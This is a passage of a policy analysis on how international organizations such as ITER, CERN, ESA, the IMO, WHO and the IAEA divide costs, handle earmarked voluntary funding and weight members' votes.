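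ITER says its members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as completed components, systems or buildings. Each member has set up a Domestic Agency, such as Europe's Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, that has its own staff and budget and orders the parts from industry. Europe originally planned to contribute a smaller share in kind. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) divides that plan into about €1.7 billion of components and €1 billion of cash, or about 63 percent in kind.

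The fixed percentages are shares of estimated values that the members agreed in advance, so they don't show how much each member really spends. Each member promised to deliver its components whatever they turned out to cost. The 2001 estimate for construction was €5.9 billion, so one-eleventh was worth about €536 million. If a member owed nine-tenths of that in components, and the components cost twice the estimate, it would spend about €1 billion but still be credited with one-eleventh.

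Members accept this risk partly because the money is spent at home. Between 2008 and 2015, Europe awarded contracts worth about €3.6 billion, and companies from at least 20 countries benefited. Members also want their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, since they hope to build commercial ones later. Every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property, even if it pays for only one-eleventh of the machine.

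The arrangement caused serious trouble during construction. The central ITER Organization was responsible for the design, but the Domestic Agencies paid for most of the parts. When the central staff changed a design, much of the extra cost fell on an agency's budget instead of their own, so they had little financial reason to stop making changes. The reactor building, which Europe was supplying, was affected most. Its specifications kept changing, partly because the equipment going inside it changed and partly because safety requirements became stricter after the Fukushima accident. By the end of 2015, Fusion for Energy put the overruns on Europe's in-kind contributions at more than €2 billion.

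Europe had already raised its planned spending in 2010, when its governments set a limit of €6.6 billion up to 2020. The original estimate for its contribution was €2.7 billion, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the limit also covered the agency's running costs and other projects.

An official management assessment in 2013 criticized poor senior leadership at the ITER Organization and called for simpler decision-making. In 2015 the members appointed a new Director-General with full authority over all technical matters, including the work of the Domestic Agencies. The number of deputies fell from seven, one for each member, to two. The members also set up a Reserve Fund, controlled by the Director-General, to compensate Domestic Agencies for design changes that the central organization makes. Members pay cash into the fund according to their construction shares. If a change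 adds €11 million to South Korea's costs, the fund can spread that amount so that Europe pays €5 million and the others €1 million each. Because the Director-General manages the money used to cover these changes, the central staff also have a reason to avoid them.

The European Commission blames ITER's troubles partly on payment in kind, but also on an immature design, weak management and the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before. These other problems would have raised costs even if the members had paid entirely in cash. The Commission represents Europe in ITER's governing council, so it had an interest in blaming the central organization, but it also criticized Fusion for Energy, which had five directors in nine years. The funding system does seem to have directly caused the separation between those who changed the design and those who paid for the changes, and the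 members created the Reserve Fund specifically to deal with that separation.

The Commission's 2017 account of ITER's recovery proved too optimistic. In 2024 ITER's management proposed a new schedule that moved full fusion operation from 2035 to 2039 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

### Contracts in proportion to contributions

The European Space Agency (ESA) collects its members' contributions in cash but tries to return the money to their industries as contracts. ESA calls this geographical return, and the more general name is industrial return. The founding treaty defines a return coefficient:

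return coefficient = country's share of the value of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

At the European Space Agency (ESA), a country that pays 5 percent of the contributions and wins 4.5 percent of the contracts has a return coefficient of 0.9. The ideal is 1. ESA gives more weight to contracts with advanced technology, so it can't satisfy a member by giving it a lot of routine work. The treaty set a lower limit of 0.8 for a country's cumulative coefficient, and members later raised it. ESA has to steer work toward countries that fall below the limit.

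CERN uses a similar ratio but gives it less influence over who wins contracts. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines the coefficient for supply contracts as a country's percentage of the contracts' total value divided by its percentage contribution to the budget over the same period. Germany contributes 20.441 percent of the budget in 2026, so if German factories supplied 16 percent of the goods by value, its coefficient would be 16 ÷ 20.441, or 0.78. CERN describes any country below 1.00 as poorly balanced.

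That status helps a country's firms but doesn't guarantee them contracts. When the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced country, CERN can let a bidder from a poorly balanced one win by matching the price, if its original bid was not much higher. It can also restrict some tenders to certain countries. For the year to February 2027, 18 of the 25 full members are poorly balanced for supply contracts, including Germany and the United Kingdom. The seven well-balanced members include France and Switzerland, CERN's two host countries. Some members will nearly always fall below the threshold of exactly 1.00, because one country can get more than its fair share only if others get less than theirs.

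The cost of ESA's rule is hard to establish, because nobody sees the bids that firms would have made under open competition. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the European Commission, recommended phasing out the rule, arguing that it splits the industry into too many small pieces and sends work to companies that aren't the most competitive. Both costs are plausible, but they don't show how much cheaper ESA's spacecraft would be without the rule. Some governments might also contribute less if their industries stopped getting the contracts, and any saving would have to be weighed against that loss.

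Letting a firm match the lowest price should cost CERN little on a single contract. The larger danger is that firms in well-balanced countries will stop bidding if they expect a competitor to match their price and take the work. Restricted tenders have a more obvious drawback, since CERN gets no bids from the firms it leaves out.

### Tests for a good basis

Members first need something they can measure, and even fleet tonnage can be open to interpretation, although ships are large and their owners have to register them. In July 2025, the council of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) reviewed years of resolutions on tonnage and ship numbering and found inconsistent wording that affected how people interpreted the rules, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). The IMO's assembly adopted a new resolution on dividing expenses that December. The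 Nautical Institute's *The IMO wraps up for 2025* (2025) links this resolution to the scheme for numbering ships.

A member's bill also depends on which ships are counted as its own. A British paper from the 1980s, *United Kingdom Assessments to IMO 1983-1987*, calculated that including the fleets of dependent territories would have raised Britain's 1987 bill by 22 percent, from £241,138 to £295,275. Measurement was harder for ITER, whose members had to agree on the value of components that nobody had yet built.

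A payer may also be able to change the measure to its own advantage. A flag state could cut its IMO bill by shrinking its register, but it has little reason to, because it would lose registration fees. *Preparation of the Table of Tonnages* explains that the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which coordinates the charting of the seas, uses a table of fleet tonnage to set both payments and votes. This discourages countries from understating their fleets, because they would lose votes as well as save money. At CERN, a product's country of origin is where it was made or last underwent a major transformation. A company could therefore improve a country's figures by moving the final stage of production there.

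Curl argues that an international AI organization should charge members by a measure of benefit that suits its work. A joint research body, for example, might count the researchers from each country. If CERN divided its costs this way, Italy would pay about 70 percent more than Germany, based on CERN's personnel figures. Italy now pays less than half as much as Germany. Curl recognizes that members might try to game such a formula and suggests capping contributions and hiring on merit. Even with those safeguards, every additional scientist would raise a country's bill, which seems a poor incentive for a body that wants more researchers to take part.

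Bills should be steady enough for finance ministries to plan for, but charging by tonnage makes them change with the size of each fleet. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* found that Liberia's fleet grew by 6.1 percent in a year while Panama's shrank by 3.9 percent. *The International Maritime Organization (IMO)* reports that Panama paid 18.47 percent of the IMO's budget in 2006 and Liberia paid 7.72 percent. Liberia's share has since nearly doubled. Averaging several years' figures, as the WTO does, would make such changes more gradual, but a register that was losing ships would keep paying for some that had left.

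The last test is whether payment follows benefit or risk. Tonnage follows benefit only loosely. European owners control about 36 percent of the world's fleet, ISL reports, but only 16 percent sails under European flags. Still, flag states seem to find membership worth the price. The IMO collected 99.10 percent of its 2025 contributions, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*, one of the best rates in the UN system. Collection is easier because the sums are small and the United States, which owes most of the UN's unpaid regular dues, has only a minor share.

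None of these formulas bases charges directly on risk, although a bigger fleet probably has more accidents. An old tanker with a poor inspection record adds as much to its flag state's bill as a new, well-run ship of the same tonnage.

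## Choosing between compulsory, voluntary and earmarked payments

A formula for dividing costs determines only what members must pay. Many institutions raise most of their money in other ways, and the kind of money they accept can affect their priorities more than the formula does. The World Health Organization is the best-documented example. Each member has one vote in its governing body, the World Health Assembly, which approves each two-year budget, but most of the money comes from donors who choose what to fund.

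### How earmarking moves decisions

A hypothetical health agency receives compulsory contributions of $100 million a year. Its governing body ranks basic health services first and vaccination second, but freezes the contributions. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, after ten years the $100 million buys what $74 million bought at the start. Delegates still approve an ambitious program, because every item matters to somebody, and leave the head of the agency to find the missing money.

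A donor offers an agency $30 million over three years for a vaccination project. The agency's head signs an agreement that names the countries, the activities and the reports the donor will receive. Member states' delegates don't vote on the agreement, and the rules don't require them to, because they have already approved vaccination as one of the agency's aims.

The agency hires 40 people for the project on contracts that end with the grant, so they have a strong reason to look for another grant. When officials draft the next budget, the vaccination project has experienced staff, results to report and a donor who will probably renew. Basic health services still come first in the plan but have few staff and no donor. Delegates approve the budget, and the agency keeps spending most of its money on vaccination, its second priority.

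The governing body still decides what the agency is allowed to do, but it has lost much of its control over the agency's actual work, even though the donor never outvoted anyone. Delegates could try to review each funding agreement, but there may be too many. *Flexibly funding WHO* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) reports that WHO signed 1,300 agreements for its program budget in 2021.

WHO's polio work shows how staff can come to depend on a donor's project. In 2017 member states noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on money from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, and asked for a plan to protect WHO's key assets as that program wound down. Polio funding was still large in March 2025, when WHO's Africa office had $468 million for polio and $912 million for all its base programs, the regular health work at the core of WHO's budget.

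Voluntary contributions made up nearly 90 percent of the budget of WHO's essential medicines department between 2015 and 2018, according to *The Political Economy of the World Health Organization Model Lists*. An official from an international organization said in an interview that most of the funding now went to prequalification, in which WHO checks the quality of medicines that other agencies buy. Meanwhile, WHO's list of essential medicines has too little money and staff for a systematic search for drugs it has missed, so it depends heavily on applications from outsiders. Budget figures for activities within the department aren't public, so the evidence for a shift toward prequalification comes partly from interviews.

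### Where WHO's money comes from

In the 1970s compulsory contributions supplied about three-quarters of WHO's revenue. The Assembly stopped raising them in real terms in the early 1980s, and in 1993 it stopped adjusting them for inflation. Voluntary contributions had overtaken compulsory ones by the early 1990s. Iwunna and colleagues calculate that the voluntary share of the program budget then rose from 75 percent in 2010–11 to 88 percent in 2020–21.

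The pandemic exaggerates the last figure, because donors gave so much extra money that WHO received $8.0 billion against an approved budget of $5.84 billion. Compulsory contributions, at a little under $1 billion, were 12 percent of the money received but about 17 percent of the approved budget. The long-term trend is still clear. It began when the members, through the Assembly, froze their own compulsory contributions and donors filled the gap.

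WHO divides voluntary contributions by how tightly donors restrict them. "Core" contributions support the budget as a whole, "thematic" ones support a broad field, and "specified" ones pay for particular programs or projects. Only core contributions are as flexible as compulsory money. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) put flexible money at 42 percent of the funding for base programs: 19 percent from compulsory contributions, 9 percent from core voluntary contributions, and 14 percent from program support costs, a charge that WHO adds to donors' grants to cover administration. About a third of WHO's flexible money therefore comes from a charge on its less flexible money, and this income shrinks when donors leave.

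An institution can have most of its budget funded and still run short of money for salaries. In March 2025 WHO had secured or expected 96 percent of its base budget, but it still forecast a $317 million shortfall for existing staff. Much of the available money was earmarked, so WHO could not use it to fill gaps elsewhere.

The table compares seven areas of work in the 2024–25 base budget. "Technical budget" means the base budget without leadership and administration. The last two columns come from WHO's figures for March 2025, either directly or by calculation.

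| Area of work | Approved budget ($ million) | Money available (% of approved budget) | Share of technical budget (%) | Share of flexible money for technical work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential health services | 1,534.7 | 107 | 39 | 38 |
| Access to medicines and vaccines | 319.0 | 100 | 8 | 6 |
| Preventing epidemics | 323.8 | 76 | 8 | 4 |
| Data and innovation | 345.6 | 63 | 9 | 11 |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | 485.7 | 58 | 12 | 14 |
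| Preparing countries for emergencies | 404.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Reducing financial hardship from health costs | 112.7 | 44 | 3 | 2 |

The best-funded area includes many disease programs that attract earmarked grants. Emergency preparedness had funding for half of its approved budget a few years after the pandemic. The gaps were larger in some regions. For work on financial hardship, the Africa office had 17 percent of its budget, compared with 72 percent at headquarters.

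WHO's own allocations also help explain the uneven funding. The last two columns are nearly the same, so WHO was distributing its flexible money roughly in proportion to the approved budget, although it says it uses this money to help fill gaps. Essential health services got the largest share even though they already had more than their budget, while work on financial hardship got slightly less than its proportional share. WHO defends the first choice by saying that essential services are a high priority and have the largest budget. It also had $369 million of base funding left to distribute, which could have changed this pattern. Still, the secretariat seems to have done more to follow the Assembly's priorities than to offset the donors' priorities.

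Essential health services had about $108 million more than their approved budget, but the three worst-funded areas were short a total of $471 million, so moving the surplus would not have covered the shortfall. Donors had restricted too much of the money, and donors and members had also given too little for those areas.

Two other programs probably weren't overfunded, even though polio had 160 percent of its approved budget and emergency operations had 158 percent. WHO warns against reading these figures as surpluses because spending depends on events. The $1 billion approved for emergencies was only an estimate, and by March 2025 WHO had raised the allocation to $2.757 billion. Emergency operations had 57 percent of that higher amount.

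An institution can depend on one donor much more for a single program than for its budget as a whole. The United States provided nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, but Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that it financed about half of the tuberculosis programs and 75 percent of those for HIV and sexually transmitted diseases. After the United States announced its departure, WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026) that by October 2026 it had secured 95 percent of the resources it needed for the period, "with some pockets of poverty".

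### The plan to raise compulsory contributions

In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise compulsory contributions in steps until they covered half of the base budget by 2030–31. That share is measured against the 2022–23 base budget, according to *The Trump presidency*, an article on global health. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* puts the target at $2.182 billion. Members approved a 20 percent rise in 2023 and another in May 2025.

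| Two-year budget | Compulsory contributions ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2022–23, before the increases | about 957 |
| 2024–25, as members approved them | 1,148 |
| 2024–25, without the unpaid US contributions | 887 |
| 2026–27, if the United States had stayed | about 1,386 |
| 2026–27, without the United States | about 1,075 |
| Target for 2030–31 | 2,182 |

The 2026–27 figures are twice the 2026 amounts given in Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Two increases of 20 percent should have raised WHO's compulsory income by 44 percent, but without the United States the total is only 12 percent higher than when the plan began. If the United States had stayed, two more increases of about 25 percent each would have reached the target. The remaining members would now have to accept two increases of about 42 percent each to reach it.

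On these figures, compulsory contributions now amount to about 26 percent of the base budget. Part of that improvement comes from cutting the budget, since the same sum would have been only 20 percent of the $5.3 billion WHO originally planned. The 26 percent share also depends on members paying in full. According to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), they paid only about 70 percent of their 2025 contributions, leaving more than $184 million outstanding, most of it probably owed by the United States. Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* puts the compulsory share at only 17 percent, but that figure appears to describe the period before the second increase took effect. The same analysis found that specified money had grown to 91 percent of voluntary contributions, so donors were moving in the opposite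 direction from the plan.

China resisted the second increase before the vote, while the African group of 47 countries supported it. China had a financial reason to resist, because its share of the UN scale was rising by almost a third at the same time. If WHO followed that scale closely, the two changes together raised China's bill by about 57 percent.

A decision on the next increase is due in May 2027. Tedros has said the purpose is a WHO that is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). He has an interest in saying this because flexible money also gives his secretariat more freedom.

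### What the Gates Foundation paid for

The Gates Foundation, an American philanthropic foundation, supplied 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, more than any government except the United States. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London went through more than 36,000 grants on the foundation's website and picked out those it made to WHO from 2000 to 2024. They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion and sorted them by disease, health issue and activity. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* and CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* report these results:

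| Purpose | Grants ($ million) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | 3,200 | 58 |
| Vaccines and related projects | 2,900 | 53 |
| Malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases | 296.9 | 5.4 |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 240.2 | 4.4 |
| Nutrition | 70.7 | 1.3 |
| Smoking | 51.8 | 0.9 |
| Strengthening health systems | 37.4 | 0.7 |
| Water and sanitation | 11.8 | 0.2 |

The categories overlap because much of the polio money pays for vaccines. All of the grants in an earlier version of the analysis, Kennedy's *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, were earmarked. The foundation's share of funding also varies greatly by subject. In 2022 and 2023, it provided 56.5 percent of WHO's polio funding.

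These figures show what the foundation chose to support, but not what WHO would have done without it. The researchers point out that non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide but received less than 1 percent of the foundation's money. Yet WHO would have had no more money for heart disease if the foundation had given it nothing. The grants would have harmed that work only if they drew away flexible money, managers or attention, or made governments feel less need to pay. Any of these could have happened, but a count of grants can't show whether they did.

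Polio is also a weak example of a donor imposing its own agenda, because the World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating the disease in 1988, 12 years before the foundation existed in its present form. Still, the foundation's money may well have kept the campaign larger and running longer than the members would have on their own. WHO told CIDRAP that work in one area of health can strengthen others. The foundation said it hoped its share of WHO's funding would shrink as governments paid more. The researchers put much of the blame on governments for letting compulsory contributions fall behind WHO's needs for four decades.

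### Research on donor control and performance

The political scientist Erin Graham, who has studied how the UN as a whole came to depend on restricted money, argues that the way an organization is funded changes how it is governed. Members who pay compulsory contributions have to decide together how to spend the money. When a donor can restrict a gift, the donor and the secretariat make the important decision by contract, and the other members have little part in it.

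In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), Graham uses historical records to trace this change to small revisions of the funding rules. Soon after the UN's founding, members created voluntary programs alongside the compulsory budget, and at first limited what donors could demand. They relaxed some of those limits in the 1960s, but few people expected much to follow, and donors used the new freedom on a large scale only decades later. This sequence supports the claim that rules mattered, because donors could not have earmarked so much if the rules had still forbidden it. But there is no second UN that kept the old rules to compare with, and donor governments might have found another way around an assembly they no longer controlled, such as setting up separate organizations.

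In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) examined 7,571 development projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Projects with earmarked funding performed worse and were less cost-effective. The researchers propose that this is because each donor wants its own reports and checks, so staff spend more on supervision and have less time for the work itself.

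Donors may choose to earmark money for difficult projects that would have gone badly anyway. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues also used instrumental variables for the World Bank. This method relies on an outside factor that changes how much earmarked money a project gets but doesn't otherwise affect how well the project performs. If the factor meets that condition, the remaining difference in performance is due to the earmarking. No statistical test can fully prove that it does, so readers have to judge whether the assumption is plausible. The results are still the best evidence that earmarking worsens project performance, and *Informal state influence in international organizations* cites other research that found similar damage to planning and management.

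This may not apply to a laboratory or an inspectorate to the same extent. Researchers can compare a development bank's projects because each has its own budget and rating, but the results of inspectors or climate scientists are harder to grade. Lower performance is also different from donor control. A donor's reporting demands could make a project slower and more expensive without changing the institution's priorities, and a donor could also redirect an institution whose projects still run efficiently.

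*Migration Governance Through Funding*, a review of research on earmarking, notes that organizations also influence what donors choose to fund. Their officials know where the needs are, write proposals and approach the donors most likely to agree. The grant agreement would look the same whether an official had the idea and the donor agreed to pay for it, or the donor dictated the terms.

### The case for voluntary money

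Voluntary contributions let some members act without waiting for the rest. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave WHO about $2.2 billion more than its approved budget, mainly for emergencies and polio. Members could hardly have negotiated a similar increase in compulsory contributions during a pandemic. Voluntary contributions can also fund work that members would not approve by consensus, such as the UN's donor-funded counter-terrorism projects.

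However, donors respond more readily to an emergency they can see than to one that might happen. Sassmannshausen reports that by May 2026 WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

Voluntary money can come with few restrictions and from a wide range of countries. WHO had $398 million in core voluntary contributions by March 2025, up from $238 million at the same point in the previous budget period. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* reported 44 first-time voluntary donors, including seven low-income countries. But ten contributors provided 57 percent of all WHO's funds in 2024–25. In 2020, high-income countries and donors based in them gave 90 percent of the voluntary money. Iwunna and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that upper-middle-income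 countries gave less in total than lower-middle-income ones.

Compulsory contributions are less secure than the name suggests. When the United States announced its withdrawal from WHO, the secretariat wrote off about $261 million in compulsory contributions for 2024–25 and lost $259 million in unspent voluntary contributions. The legal duty to pay made almost no difference to the size of the loss. However, compulsory funding does come from a wider range of payers, and the remaining money can be moved to where it is most needed.

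### Inspections and technical cooperation at the IAEA

Under the IAEA's Statute, members pay compulsory contributions toward the regular budget, which covers the cost of its nuclear inspections, known as safeguards. The agency's technical cooperation, such as help with cancer treatment or crop research, depends mainly on a voluntary fund.

If governments could choose which inspections to pay for, a state under suspicion could claim that its enemies had hired the inspectors, and a generous donor might expect gentler treatment. Compulsory funding prevents members from paying for inspections of their rivals, but large payers can still apply pressure by withholding their contributions.

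The IAEA's voluntary fund has some features of a compulsory one. Members agree on a target each year, and the IAEA tells each country what its share would be under a scale similar to the regular budget's. Contributions toward the target go into a common pool. Donors can separately support particular projects, including ones that the Board of Governors has approved but the fund can't afford. The Board therefore still decides which projects are acceptable, but donors influence which of them go ahead.

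Many developing countries object to this division. They regard technical cooperation as part of what they were promised in return for accepting inspections, and have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". In their view, the IAEA guarantees funding for the work that rich countries care about most and relies on voluntary payments for the rest. Funding both kinds of work from the compulsory budget would address the objection, but the largest payers have resisted big increases in that budget.

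Voluntary contributions also sometimes pay for work that was decided collectively. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the IAEA relied on them for much of the additional monitoring. The agency's Board, not the donors, had authorized this work, but an important part of the inspections could have stopped if the donors had lost interest.

Curl proposes testing a new AI organization by asking whether it could carry out its core functions if it lost every voluntary contribution. The same test can be applied to existing bodies. The IAEA's routine inspections would largely pass, but WHO would fail badly. By March 2025, with nine months of the budget period left, WHO had spent $1,038 million of flexible money on its workforce, more than the $884 million in compulsory contributions it expected for base programs over the full two years.

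### Rules for accepting earmarked money

An institution that needs earmarked money can still set terms for accepting it. The legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, whose proposals Curl summarizes, recommends requiring a minimum number of donors for each project, capping the share of a program's budget that any one donor can provide, and deciding in advance which conditions are acceptable. Under the last rule, an institution might let a donor earmark money for vaccines, but not for coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's own country.

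Requiring a minimum number of donors makes it harder for one government to use an institution for its own purposes. Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Knack (2017) found support for this idea in *Which Donors, Which Funds?*, a study of World Bank trust funds. Donors tended to join larger groups when the money was for global problems, and smaller ones when they had particular interests to pursue. But a donor that wants to control a $50 million project could still meet the minimum by asking four friendly governments to put in $10,000 each.

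A cap deals with that trick, at a price. If the other donors together give an amount V, and no donor may provide more than a fraction c of the total, the most that one donor can give is:

maximum contribution = V × c ÷ (1 − c)

Under a 50 percent cap, a donor can give no more than all the others combined. Suppose a $100 million HIV program gets $75 million from one government, the share of WHO's HIV funding that came from the United States. Under the cap, that government could give only $25 million, and the program would shrink by half unless others gave more. For polio, where the Gates Foundation provided 56.5 percent in 2022–23, the same cap would cut funding by 13 percent. The cap would cut funding most in the programs that depend most on one donor. An institution could phase in the cap, or let a donor exceed it if the extra money carries no restrictions.

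A cap that counts only the donor named in the final agreement would also miss indirect payments, and so underestimate some donors' shares. Iwunna and colleagues note that the Gates Foundation also funds Gavi, a vaccine partnership that in turn gives money to WHO. Governments also give WHO money through other UN agencies.

A list of acceptable conditions would prevent the crudest abuses, such as a donor using an international agency to create orders for its own factories. It would do little about the imbalance in the Gates grants, because restricting a single grant to polio or vaccines is reasonable, and the imbalance appears only when hundreds of such grants are added together. To correct it, the governing body would need to look at each program's total funding and direct flexible money to the underfunded ones, which WHO was doing only to a limited extent in 2025.

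That requires more flexible money. The independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 wanted compulsory contributions to cover two-thirds of WHO's base budget, and WHO's own emergencies oversight committee thought that even 100 percent might be possible. Members settled on half. The paper *The Trump presidency* called in November 2025 for faster progress toward a larger compulsory share. *International organizations and differentiated universality* (Haug, Gulrajani and Weinlich, 2022) argues that compulsory contributions are an underused tool in the wider UN system, because they make every member a funder while taking account of what each can afford. Baumann and Haug would combine reform of compulsory contributions with rules to make voluntary funding more transparent and keep it in line with what members have agreed.

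Moving money from earmarked grants to a common budget is difficult because governments give up some control over it. A finance ministry can tell its parliament exactly which clinics a grant paid for, but for a contribution to the common budget it can only point to a percentage of WHO's total spending. A large donor that expects to be outvoted in the Assembly has even less reason to make the change. Smaller members would gain more say over the money, but most would also have to pay more.

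## Allocating votes and measuring what each is worth

A government that expects to be outvoted on a common budget can keep its money out of that budget, as WHO's donors do by earmarking, or ask for a voting rule that suits it better. The UN General Assembly gives each member one vote, so Tuvalu has as many votes as the United States. Weighted voting gives members votes roughly in line with what they pay. Under a double majority rule, a proposal passes only if its supporters make up a majority of members and contribute a majority of the money.

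Most international organizations do not weight their members' votes. Forethought cites a data set of 266 organizations in which about 45 percent decided by majority with equal votes, 35 percent required unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes. Development banks and organizations that manage trade in a commodity are the usual examples of weighted voting.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose countries A, B and C pay 60, 30 and 10 percent of a budget and have votes in the same proportion. A proposal needs 75 percent of the votes to pass. A and B together have 90 percent, but A and C have only 70, and B and C have 40. C's votes therefore never change the outcome. B has half as many votes as A but the same power, since neither can pass anything without the other.

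The Banzhaf index, the best-known voting power index, puts numbers on this. It starts from a list of every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. Then:

Banzhaf index = winning groups to which the member is critical ÷ the sum of these counts for all members

The example has two winning groups, A with B and all three together. A and B are each critical to both groups, and C is critical to neither. The counts add up to four, two each for A and B, so A and B each have 50 percent of the power and C has none.

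The next table keeps the payments the same and changes only the rule.

| Rule for passing a proposal | Power of A, which pays 60% | Power of B, which pays 30% | Power of C, which pays 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, two of three needed | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Votes by payment, more than half needed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Votes by payment, 75% needed | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two of three members, who also pay more than half the money | 60% | 20% | 20% |
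| Unanimity | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A's 60 percent of the votes can give it complete control or no more power than C has, depending on the decision threshold. The threshold matters as much as the distribution of votes, though members tend to argue more about the distribution.

Real institutions have produced results this odd. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, recalls that Luxembourg once had a vote in the European Community's council that could not affect the outcome. The other five members had four or two votes each, and most proposals needed 12 votes to pass. Because the five members' votes always added up to an even number, they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's single vote would have made a difference.

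The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, so it reflects only the voting rules and does not account for countries that nearly always vote together.

### CERN's two counts

Each CERN member has one vote in the Council, the organization's governing body. But the Council normally acts on money matters only after a recommendation from the Finance Committee, where members' payments count in the voting. Comparisons of international organizations usually mention only the one-vote rule. Forethought's table, for example, lists CERN as unweighted, which is correct for the Council but leaves out the committee.

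The same member states sit on the committee, and each again has one vote. In the committee's terms of reference, however, CERN (2022) sets three tests for a recommendation on the annual budget:

- Two-thirds of the states voting must be in favor. Abstentions don't count.
- The states in favor must pay at least 70 percent of the contributions of all the states present. Here an abstention counts as a vote against.
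- They must also pay at least 51 percent of the contributions of all members, present or not.

CERN's *Member States' Contributions* gives the percentages needed to apply these tests in 2026. If all 25 members attend and vote, a two-thirds majority requires 17 states. The 17 that pay least, from Estonia up to Belgium, together pay 22.72 percent, so they pass the first test but fail the other two by a wide margin. The six that pay most (Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) pay 70.19 percent, which is just enough, but they need another 11 states.

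With everyone present, more than 30 percent of the money is enough to block a recommendation:

| States voting against | Share of contributions (%) | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44 | No |
| Germany and Spain | 27.46 | No |
| United Kingdom and France | 28.04 | No |
| Germany and Italy | 30.08 | Yes |
| Germany and France | 33.40 | Yes |
| Germany and United Kingdom | 35.52 | Yes |
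| The nine smallest payers | 5.82 | Yes, because only 16 states remain |

Two members can block a decision only if one of them is Germany. Germany and Italy together exceed the blocking threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a small change in either country's income could leave them short of it. Small payers can also block a decision, but it takes nine of them.

Countries that want to block a recommendation have to attend the vote, because abstentions and absences are counted differently. If Germany and Italy abstain, the recommendation fails even if the other 23 states vote for it, because those states pay only 69.92 percent of contributions. If Germany and Italy are absent, the same 23 states can pass it, because they pay all of the contributions represented in the room and well over 51 percent of the total.

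The 51 percent test protects large payers that are absent. A quorum is only 13 states, so without the test, states that pay a small share of the total could recommend a budget. If Germany, the United Kingdom and France all stayed away, the other 22 members, which together pay 51.52 percent of the total, could recommend a budget only if nearly all of them agreed.

The medium-term plan must win a simple majority of the states voting and pass the same two financial tests as the budget. The scale of contributions needs two-thirds of all members and 51 percent of all contributions. Contracts need only a simple majority of states, so large payers have no extra power over which companies get the work.

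### What a recommendation is worth

The CERN Council doesn't have to follow its Finance Committee. When a proposal needs the committee's positive recommendation and fails to get one, the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) require the Council to discuss it without voting, then send it back to the management for changes or to the committee for reconsideration. If the committee fails to recommend it a second time, the Council may vote anyway. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the states voting, regardless of how much each state contributes.

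In theory, the 17 smallest payers could eventually adopt a budget against the wishes of eight countries that pay 77 percent of it. Germany and Italy can delay a budget and force a second round of bargaining, but they cannot veto it.

In practice the recommendation seems to carry much more weight. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, written while CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider, stated that the Council had not taken decisions that contradicted the committee's recommendations, and called for this to continue. This evidence is old, and the two bodies would agree most of the time under any rule because the same governments sit in both. But small members also have a good reason not to use their majority, because the governments they outvoted would have to provide most of the money for the budget.

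Members added the financial tests to a system of equal votes, and then extended them. An earlier draft resolution from CERN set a threshold of two-thirds of contributions for decisions on the medium-term plan, the annual budget and the inflation index. Its stated reason was that financial decisions should have enough support "in terms of budgetary contributions". The later draft proposed a 51 percent test for nearly all the committee's other decisions, citing the expected arrival of new members as one reason. It also reduced the financial weight of any state that had not paid in full. The extension was to last until the collider was complete. The collider started up in 2008, and the 51 percent test was still in the committee's rules in 2022.

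Payment gives CERN's largest members a strong position in the negotiations before the formal vote, but no advantage in the vote itself.

### ITER's mixture of unanimity and weighted votes

ITER's members balanced the influence of larger contributors against equality among members by requiring unanimity for some decisions but not others. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), the ITER Council must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget for each phase, change how costs are shared or admit a member. It must also be unanimous on loans, the staff regulations, the main management structure and the voting system itself. India, which covers one-eleventh of the construction cost, can therefore block any of these decisions, just as Europe can with its five-elevenths share.

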